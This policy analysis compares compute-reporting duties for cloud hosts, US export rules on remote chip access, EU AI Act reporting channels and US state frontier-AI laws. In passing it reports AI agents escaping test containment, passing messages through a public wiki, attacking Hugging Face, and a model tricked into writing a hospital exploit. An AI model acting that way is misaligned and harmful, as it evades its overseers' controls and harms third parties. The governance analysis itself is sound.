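*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and colleagues, found that a cloud provider can estimate a job's size and type from its own measurements. Each measurement supports a different part of the estimate.

| What the host measures | What it can infer | What it still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and hours | The most operations the job could have used | How much of the work was useful |
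| Power | How hard the chips are working, and whether the load is steady | What they are calculating |
| Traffic between chips | Whether thousands of chips are working on one job | The model's design and training data |
| Traffic in and out of the data centre | When the customer brings in or removes very large files | What the files contain |

A large training run is hard to hide from the company that supplies the electricity. With their servers and cooling, 100,000 H100 chips draw roughly 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use. During training, the chips usually run at a steady load for weeks and constantly exchange updates. When the public uses a finished model, smaller groups of chips answer separate requests, and the load rises and falls with demand.

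This difference is becoming less clear. In a later stage of training, developers have a model attempt many tasks and adjust it based on how well it did. Generating these attempts looks much like serving customers, so a cloud provider might count the work as ordinary use, even though the proposal defined training broadly enough to include it.

Estimates near the threshold are also uncertain. If the chips in the example worked at 30% of their theoretical speed rather than 40%, the same 69 million chip-hours would come to only 0.75 × 10^26 operations, and at 50% to 1.25 × 10^26. The host might need the customer's figures to tell whether it had to report.

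Even a perfect count of the computing used in a training run would not show what the model can do. Two developers can use the same amount of computing on different data and get one model that programs well and another that translates well. A developer can also add a dangerous skill afterwards with a little extra training. Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 tasks and found a weakness in its safeguards that electricity readings would not have revealed.

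DeepSeek's V3 shows that a capable model can be trained with far less computation than the reporting threshold. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) used for each token, times the number of training tokens. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or a thirtieth of the threshold. A congressional committee still later investigated DeepSeek as a threat to national security.

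Researchers disagree about how useful computing thresholds are for regulating AI. Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that the relationship between computing and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for such thresholds to work well. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accepted that computing is an imperfect proxy for risk but defended it as a first filter, because officials can measure it early and outsiders can verify it. They argued that a large run should lead to a notification and then to tests of the model. The Commerce proposal provided for notification and follow-up questions but not for tests.

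### Splitting a run between hosts

A customer who wanted to avoid a report could split a training run among several cloud providers. Suppose a developer performs 4 × 10^25 operations with one provider, copies the partly trained model to a second for another 3 × 10^25, and performs the last 3 × 10^25 with a third. The run totals 10^26 operations, but each provider handles less than half of them.

This is technically easy because the stages happen one after another. A half-trained model with a trillion parameters might fill 10 terabytes, including the extra data needed to resume training. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy that in just over two hours.

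Training across several data centres is harder than training in one. Chips in the same building exchange updates over very fast links, and slower connections between distant buildings keep them waiting. Researchers have reduced this problem by developing methods that exchange updates less often. The temporary definition required a single data centre, so it would have exempted a run spread across several, however large.

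The proposal's wording partly solved this problem for Commerce. A host had to report a deal that "could result" in a covered model, so a host that knew about the other two stages would probably have had to report its own. But the reporting section didn't require hosts to ask customers what they had trained elsewhere, or to combine their records. Commerce would have had trouble proving whether a host that didn't ask was deliberately avoiding the answer.

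Commerce could have made splitting harder by setting the reporting threshold well below the level that worried it and adding up the reports itself. If hosts reported every run above 10^25 operations, a developer would need more than ten hosts to reach 10^26 unnoticed. The identity checks would help Commerce recognise when several accounts had the same owner. The drawback would be more reports about customers whose models were of no concern.

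### The case for the duty, and the objections

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made the case for such reports shortly before Biden's order, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They took the idea from banks, which must establish who their customers are. They argued that applying it to cloud hosts could warn officials of sudden advances in AI and help the government learn enough to regulate the technology, and would allow more precise export controls. A seller has little control over a chip once it has left the country, but a host can limit how much computing a customer rents and cut off access at any time.

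In 2024, Heim and his colleagues extended the argument by describing four roles for cloud providers: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers are doing, and acting against customers who break the rules. They treated Biden's order as the beginning of the record-keeping role. Because a provider has its own figures on a training run, it could help catch a developer that described the run dishonestly.

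Privacy is an obvious objection. When Commerce first asked for views on identity checks in 2021, the 21 responses included concerns about European and Californian privacy law. Bureau of Industry and Security officials replied that they had tried to keep the proposal consistent with national and international obligations. Heim and his colleagues answered more specifically that hosts would not need to open customers' files. This is a good defence of reports on training runs, which would concern very few customers, but a weaker defence of the identity checks, which would have covered every foreign customer, including a student renting one server. Hosts would also have had to reconcile the reports with the Stored Communications Act.

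Most of the 2021 responses also expected substantial costs. Commerce acknowledged some costs, but it let each host design a programme to suit its size and risks, let small resellers adopt their supplier's programme, and offered exemptions to hosts with good security practices. Egan and Heim wanted a threshold that would change over time and spare developers who were not working at the frontier. The cost of reporting would probably be small compared with a $139 million computing bill. Most of the expense would come from checking ordinary accounts, and some respondents doubted that those checks would stop skilled hackers from hiding their identities.

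The threat of losing business to foreign hosts is more serious. Some respondents raised it about another part of the proposal, which would let Commerce restrict the accounts of particular foreigners or whole countries. Egan and Heim proposed persuading other governments to adopt similar schemes, and Heim and his colleagues also considered international adoption essential. Until that happened, a customer could perhaps have avoided the reporting requirement by signing with a foreign subsidiary of its American host, which Commerce did not count as an American provider.

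Later events suggest that customers do move. As the United States tightened its controls on selling chips to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres there rented computing power to Chinese companies that could not buy the chips. A ban is a much stronger reason to move than a report the provider must file, but these companies' success shows that alternative suppliers exist.

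A reporting duty on cloud providers cannot cover developers that train in their own data centres, as Google and Meta do. Egan and Heim presented their scheme as a complement to other measures, and Commerce proposed one such measure in September 2024. Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that companies would have had to notify BIS of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, including their plans for the next six months. This would have closed much of the gap, but the government would have had to rely on developers' reports about themselves, without the independent figures that make cloud providers useful sources.

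### After the repeal

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. His own 2021 order remained in force, and a White House notice in March 2025 still listed it among the measures taken under the cyber emergency. Commerce therefore still had instructions to propose identity checks for foreign cloud customers, but no longer had the specific instruction to make hosts report training runs. The proposal was still unfinished when AGORA copied it in March 2025, and no final version is known to have been issued by December 2026.

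The Commerce Department turned instead to export controls. In May 2025 it warned cloud companies that they might need a licence to help a customer in China or another embargoed country train a model, if they knew the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It also listed warning signs for chip suppliers to watch for and advised them to check who a data centre served. The guidance did not require anyone to report a training run.

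It also left doubt about whether Commerce could control rented computing at all. BIS's earlier advice that remote use is not an export also covered renting out computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act, which Congress was already considering when Commerce restricted Fable, would resolve this. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS require licences for remote access and punish violations.

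Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version the month before, according to McCormick's office in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill but argues that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly. The Senate had not passed the House bill by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

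On 19 November 2026, without waiting for the bill, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put into force a rule on renting advanced chips through foreign data centres. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this wording as a sign that the government disagreed internally about issuing the rule.

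A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in Macau or any of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that the limit equals about 750 H100s. On the earlier assumptions, those chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The new limit therefore covers far smaller customers than the 2023 definition did. It also applies to the computing available to a customer, so officials don't have to establish what the customer trained.

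BIS also partly dealt with splitting by counting "linked data centers" together if they share work or computing resources (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). That should catch an operator that spreads one customer over several buildings. It may not catch a customer that moves a half-trained model between unrelated hosts, although each host would have to stay below the much lower limit.

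Suppliers must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers and their ownership. If the data centre refuses to explain, the supplier must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. The control also applies when a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

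The rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts shipments to American-owned users if the supplier reports them to BIS every month. Each report must give the parties, the destination, the product, its computing power and the quantity. BIS will therefore learn from a third party where many chips are, but the reports don't cover what anyone trains on them.

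The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming it needed a new law to do this. BIS now says its rules have prohibited such rentals to Chinese companies since 2023, which National Law Review expects will surprise many companies. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deals contestable. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change the details.

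The November rule appears not to cover chips that stay in the United States, because it applies only to an export or a later transfer abroad. The 2024 proposal would have required an American host to report a Chinese developer that rented 100,000 chips in Virginia for a month. The November rule apparently does not require this, and neither measure would require a report on an American developer.

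## Reporting channels and secrecy rules in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act lets some third parties report on an AI model and specifies where the report goes and what officials may do with it. The Act requires few third parties to report anything, and its reporting rules do much less for a cloud host than for a firm that builds products on the model.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and finished AI systems, such as chatbots or programs that rank job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and give certain information to the firms that build on them. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk once training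 has taken more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the temporary threshold the US set in 2023.

The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises these developers. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, about seven weeks after Amazon's warning about Claude Fable 5.

### Downstream providers

Article 89 gives a downstream provider, a firm that builds a model into its own AI system, the right to complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. The complaint must include:

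- an explanation of why the firm counts as a downstream provider
- a point of contact at the developer
- the facts, the provisions the developer has allegedly broken, and the firm's reasons for thinking so
- any other information the firm considers relevant

To complain, a downstream provider signs a form and emails it to the AI Office, preferably with evidence, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). It must give its name. The Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially, but PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that, under the privacy statement, the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing the file and the accused company can see the file to defend itself. A small company that depends on one developer's model may well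 decide not to complain.

Identifying an infringement is the harder requirement. The Act lets downstream providers allege any breach of its rules, but the Commission's form covers only breaches of Articles 53 to 55. Because a dangerous capability is not itself a breach, the complainant has to argue that the developer failed to assess the danger or do enough about it, and the developer holds most of the evidence for that.

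### The scientific panel

The scientific panel, made up of 60 independent experts appointed in June 2026, advises the AI Office. Under Article 90, it can send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The panel doesn't have to allege a breach.

This second ground could matter for efficient models. DeepSeek's V3 was trained with about a third of the EU's compute threshold, so the Act doesn't presume that it poses a systemic risk. The panel could still argue that a model trained with that much compute was capable enough to belong in the category, and the Commission could then add it.

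An alert must name a contact at the developer and give the facts and the panel's reasons. A simple majority of the panel's members must support it, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which reproduces the panel's rules. On a 60-member panel, that means 31 votes. The majority requirement makes it difficult for one expert with a grudge or a mistaken theory to start an investigation, but it could also delay an urgent warning.

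The panel may include information it has gathered on its own initiative. An outsider could therefore send the panel a test result, though the Act doesn't require the panel to consider it. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer if the panel needs it for its work.

### What the Commission can do next

A complaint can give the AI Office the facts it needs to open an inquiry, but it doesn't prove that the developer broke the law, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission then has four main powers.

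| Article | What the Commission may do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information from the developer | The request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| 92 | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code | The documents were not enough, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require the developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | To require risk reduction, the Commission must have tested the model and found serious grounds for concern |
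| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer acted intentionally or negligently |

The percentage gives the higher limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can also fine a developer that refuses access to a model or gives misleading answers. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that an order under Article 93 usually follows a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

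Developers also have a right to be heard before officials take a measure against them. The Act applies a rule from EU product safety law that normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond. Officials can skip this step if the matter is too urgent.

The Commission can use Article 91 to demand evidence about a model only from its developer. A cloud host or an evaluator can only volunteer such evidence, so it lacks the protection that confidentiality agreements usually give to disclosures made in response to a formal demand.

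### Firms that use high-risk systems

The Act requires firms and public bodies that use "high-risk" AI systems to report, mainly to national authorities. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and the ranking of emergency calls.

Suppose an ambulance service uses an AI system to rank emergency calls by urgency, the system ranks a heart attack last, and the patient dies. Under Article 26, the service must immediately tell the company that provides the system, then any importer or distributor and the national authority. Under Article 73, the provider must also report the incident within ten days of learning about the death. The limit is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for most other serious incidents.

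A "serious incident" requires actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. Article 26 also covers some dangers that have not yet caused harm. If the ambulance service has reason to think the system is unsafe even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authority.

These duties have not yet begun. They were due in August 2026, but the amending law known as the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

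Even then, a report about the ambulance service's system may not reach the officials who supervise the underlying model. The national authority would have to recognise that the model was the cause and pass the matter on. *Recital 162*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, provides for this by letting national authorities ask the AI Office to investigate.

### Employees, contractors and shareholders

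In November 2025, the AI Office opened an online tool that lets anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models or of certain AI systems report anonymously. Officials can ask anonymous sources further questions through the tool's inbox. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among the intended users. They should receive confirmation within seven working days, learn within 14 whether the AI Office can handle the case, and normally hear within three months what it has done.

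At first the tool offered secrecy but little legal protection. The Commission warned early users that the law would not protect them from retaliation if they broke a non-disclosure agreement, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 has applied the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act. An employer may not dismiss or otherwise punish someone for a report the directive covers. The person also isn't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed they had to disclose the information to reveal the breach of the Act.

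The directive covers people who work for a company's suppliers, so it probably covers an engineer at a cloud host that supplies computing power to a developer. The host itself does not qualify, because only a human being can be a reporting person, but the directive forbids retaliation against a company that a reporting person owns or works for.

Like a downstream provider, the engineer needs to suspect a breach of the law, but a reasonable suspicion that one has happened or is very likely to happen is enough. Protection may also be hard to enforce outside Europe. If a Californian developer dismissed an employee in San Francisco for writing to the AI Office, the employee would probably have to rely on American law.

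### What the Code of Practice asks developers to collect

Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, but many incidents happen in other companies' products. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, therefore asks developers to gather information from outside sources. The Code is voluntary, and developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, while Meta has not.

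Developers that sign the chapter on safety and security agree to help downstream firms, users and other third parties report serious incidents, to the developer or to the authorities, by telling them which reporting channels exist. They also agree to look for incidents in police reports, news coverage, social media and research papers. They then report what they know about the harm, the sequence of events and the model's part in it.

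The Code sets different deadlines for a developer's first report to the AI Office:

- **Serious disruption of critical infrastructure:** two days
- **Serious cybersecurity breach:** five days
- **Death of a person:** ten days
- **Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment:** 15 days

These periods begin when the developer learns that its model was involved. If a hospital sends clear evidence of an attack by the developer's model, the period begins then, even if the developer still wants to carry out a long internal investigation. If the incident continues, the developer must send updates every four weeks.

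The Code also gives some independent evaluators more freedom to publish than METR and Redwood Research had at OpenAI. Developers promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for good-faith testing, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. A developer can still decide which applicants meet its criteria for access.

The deadlines do not apply to a dangerous capability that has not caused harm. Developers must cover such capabilities in the risk assessments they send to the AI Office, but a downstream firm that discovers one does not trigger a deadline by reporting it.

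### Cloud hosts and investors

The AI Act has no reporting channel designed for the information that a cloud host or investor with no AI product of its own is most likely to have. Renting computing power to a developer or owning its shares doesn't make a company a downstream provider. Reselling access to a model probably doesn't either, because the reseller has not built the model into a system. Amazon would be in a better position than a company that only invests if it sold its own Claude-based product in the EU.

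Article 85 lets any person or company complain about a breach of the Act. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, points out that the complainant doesn't need a professional connection to the provider. But the AI Office accepts these complaints only about AI systems that it supervises directly, including those built by the same company as the underlying model. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* expressly excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55.

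An investor could therefore use the form to complain that a developer's chatbot fails to tell users they are talking to a machine, but not that the developer ignored its model's ability to attack banks.

The host could still write to the AI Office informally. The Office may investigate on its own initiative, and the Act does not prevent the host's chief executive from calling a commissioner. But the host would have no right to a reference number or a reply, and the Act would not excuse it from its contract with the developer. One of the host's engineers could use the anonymous tool and would have better legal protection than the company.

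The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission when a model passes 10^25 operations, but it doesn't require the cloud host to confirm the number, even though hosts have many of the figures on computing use. An open letter to EU leaders in November complained that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for the means to check their claims, including those about computing use (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

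### What officials must keep secret

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act, including outside experts, to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information, along with investigations and national security. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it. Members of the scientific panel have a separate duty of confidentiality.

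The article protects a developer's secret regardless of who supplied it. If an evaluator gives the AI Office the developer's unpublished training method, officials must protect it as if the developer had sent it.

The secrecy rules allow the Commission and national authorities to exchange information with each other and issue warnings. These bodies may also give confidential information to regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement with them that adequately protects it. With such an agreement, the AI Office could tell CAISI in Washington about a dangerous model without publishing anything.

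The public can ask for the Commission's documents under a separate EU law. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A report on a widespread danger might meet that test.

Article 78 applies to information that officials have received. It doesn't release an informant from a promise to keep the information secret. The EU's trade secrets directive partly solves this problem by protecting anyone who reveals a secret to expose misconduct or illegal activity in the public interest. This exception covers organizations as well as individuals, unlike the US immunity for disclosures to officials. But it applies only to disclosures that expose some kind of wrongdoing, and it may not defeat a claim for breach of contract.

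### The first four months of enforcement

Within weeks, the Commission used its power to request information. Lawyers disagree about the date, with Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* giving 24 August and Mondaq giving 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety and security. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

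On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on the incident in which its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, to exchange messages. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, refused to say when the report had arrived. Cornelißen considers the date important because OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly on 5 September. Without the date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported on time.

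In October the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' escapes from test environments. The scientific panel helped to write the questions. The AI Office asked the companies to report every case in which a model had broken containment, and to say whether it had affected the EU and what they had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission asked for more details in November. It received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

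KultureGeek also attributes Anthropic's incidents to a configuration error at Irregular, the company that ran the tests. If so, Irregular has evidence that the Commission would want, but the known requests went only to the developers.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter as saying that by early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

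The companies may argue that the Act doesn't apply, because it largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think the exemption covers these incidents. A Commission official told reporters that the rules would apply once a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). The Commission can also cite Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks that arise during development. If the companies win the argument, the EU channels will be least useful for unreleased models, which are the ones governments most need early warning about.

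By early December, no complaint from a downstream provider and no qualified alert had become public. Complaints are confidential, so the AI Office may have received some. But the Commission's known safety inquiries followed public disclosures and developers' own statements, with no sign that a third party started any of them through the new channels.

### A European company finds a dangerous capability

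Suppose a Dutch company sells hospitals a program that checks their software for errors. The program is built on an American developer's most capable model, which is sold in the EU. An engineer finds that the model will write a working attack on a hospital's patient records if she describes the task as a routine repair. She has tested this only on a copy of the software, so nobody has been harmed.

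The company has no legal duty to tell the AI Office, because there has been no serious incident and building on a general-purpose model doesn't in itself create a duty to report its capabilities. It would be sensible to tell the developer first, since the developer could block the technique within days, but the Act doesn't require this. The company could go to the AI Office immediately.

If the developer dismisses the finding, the company can complain under Article 89 because it has built the model into its own product. Its lawyer would argue under Article 55 that the developer had not done enough to reduce the risk of cyberattacks. The best evidence would be the exact prompts and answers, the number of attempts that succeeded, results from competing models, and any public claim by the developer that its safeguards block such requests.

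The AI Office gives the complaint a reference number. The Commission's page for complainants lists no deadline for a decision, so the company may have to wait. Officials can first repeat the test, since the model is already on sale. They can then request the developer's risk assessment and, if that isn't enough, demand access for a fuller evaluation. The scientific panel could speed this up with an alert if 31 members agreed.

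Meanwhile, the developer can read the complaint and find out who sent it. The developer might then end the company's access to the model, which could put the company out of business. Article 89 doesn't forbid this. The engineer could have reported through the anonymous tool instead, if the AI Office accepted that she had a professional connection to the developer. The whistleblower directive might then protect both her and her employer from retaliation, though she would need to show that she qualified.

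If the tests confirm the danger, the Commission can require the developer to fix the model or restrict it in the EU. The developer would normally have at least ten working days, or two weeks, to respond first. By comparison, the US controls on Fable lasted only 18 days. Replies to the October inquiry took even longer, arriving about six weeks after the inquiry became public, according to KultureGeek.

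In June 2026 the US government had Fable taken offline the day after Andy Jassy called. Under the European procedure, Fable might have stayed available for weeks even if it was as dangerous as officials feared, unless the Commission treated the matter as urgent. But Anthropic would have seen the written evidence, and officials would have had to test the model before ordering the company to reduce a systemic risk.

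## US state laws and the protection of people who report

Three US states have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. Each law lets outsiders report incidents to a state office, but none requires them to report anything. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law that began as SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

All three laws apply to developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 operations to train. They put most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table compares these laws and omits each state's other legislation.

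| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives an outsider's report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Developer's deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Developer's deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
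| First yearly summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Independent audits | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Rule against retaliation | For safety staff | None | For safety staff |

### What counts as an incident

An outsider's report has to concern a "critical safety incident". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds, and the other two states copied the list:

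- Someone obtains or alters a model's weights without permission, and a person is injured or dies.
- A "catastrophic risk" turns into actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person is injured or dies.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

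A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that one event will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

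Amazon's finding about Claude Fable 5 would not have qualified, because nobody had been harmed. It might not have qualified even if it had led to a disaster, because Amazon's researchers got the model to help a person find software flaws, and the law covers cyberattacks only when the model acts with little or no supervision. If a human hacker directed Claude step by step and shut down a power grid, the damage could exceed $1 billion and still not count as a catastrophic risk under the law.

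Anthropic's defence that other AI models could find the same flaws would not have mattered under this definition. The law excludes publicly available information only if it is available in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model".

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, in the state's view, the July attack on Hugging Face did not qualify either. KQED said the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests meant to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. An official could have argued that some of the agents' behaviour met the fourth definition, but would still have had to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

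California officials may have heard about the attack anyway. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, without naming them.

OpenAI has since asked California to broaden the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information. This would probably cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. But the duty would still fall on the developer, so the victim would gain no new right to information.

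### California's reporting office

Developers and members of the public can file incident reports confidentially through the same website, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The form must have fields for the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model.

A victim of an attack by an AI model may be unable to tell the state whether the model was large enough for SB 53 to cover or whether its developer had been using it internally. Hugging Face couldn't have answered either question until it learned whose model had attacked it.

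The office must review developers' reports, but it only "may review" those from the public. The law doesn't require it to acknowledge an outsider's report or explain what it did with one. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, treats how incident information is sorted as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It also concludes that the state will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

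The statute exempts any critical incident report submitted to the office from California's public-records law. This appears to include reports from the public, although CalMatters (2025) describes the exemption as covering reports from companies and their employees. The office or the Attorney General may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, other state agencies or the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

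From 1 January 2027 the office must also send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly summary, with companies' identities removed and the information combined. It covers only incidents the office has reviewed, so it won't show that an outsider sent a report if officials left that report unread.

SB 53 provides no similar channel for an outsider who thinks a developer has broken the law but knows of no incident. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the act by releasing a coding model in breach of the company's own safety commitments, and OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Outsiders can make such accusations because large developers must publish their safety frameworks and follow them. But only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, of at most $1 million per violation.

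### New York's shorter deadline

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of RAISE on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer determines that an incident has happened, or earlier if it learns enough to reasonably believe so (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). Illinois uses the same test of reasonable belief, while California's 15-day period starts when the developer discovers the incident.

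New York's wording gives a private warning more force than California's. If a hospital sends a developer clear logs of a deadly attack by its model, the developer can't delay its report to New York until it has finished its own investigation. In California, it could more easily argue that it had not yet discovered anything. All three laws also require developers to publish a way to contact them, so a victim should be able to find out how to reach the developer.

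The three state laws set different deadlines for reporting an incident. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If that had been a reportable incident and all three laws had been in force, OpenAI would have had to report it to New York and Illinois by 23 July and to California by 4 August.

Under RAISE, New York will also learn which investors might know something about a developer. A large developer must give the state a list of everyone who owns at least 5% of it if it is privately held, or at least 50% if it is publicly traded. Amazon's stake in Anthropic would therefore appear on the list only while Anthropic remained private. Illinois has the same rule.

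### Who hears from the auditor in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, and many of its duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor each year. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days to comply.

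The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, which would rule out Amazon as an auditor of Anthropic. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must let the auditor see whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer may require the auditor to work on the developer's premises, take no copies or notes, and keep what it learns confidential.

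Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports to its client, the developer. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the Attorney General. These officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact it to protect trade secrets or security. The law exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials might sometimes obtain one.

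The audit is also limited to whether the developer has followed the act's section on safety frameworks and public reports. An auditor could find that a developer had followed its framework and still worry that the model is dangerous. The act doesn't require the auditor to tell the state about that worry, and a confidentiality clause might forbid it.

Neither SB 53 nor RAISE requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Two bills in California's 2025–26 session dealt with auditors. One of them, SB 813, would in its 2025 form let the state approve private bodies to certify models that developers chose to submit. Those bodies would send the Attorney General and the Legislature a yearly report of combined results.

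The 2025 version of AB 1405 would make AI auditors register with a state agency before doing audits that state law requires. Anyone could complain to the agency about an auditor's misconduct, but the auditor would give its findings to the client. Both bills lapsed when the session ended unless Governor Gavin Newsom approved them by the end of September 2026.

### Which employees the laws protect

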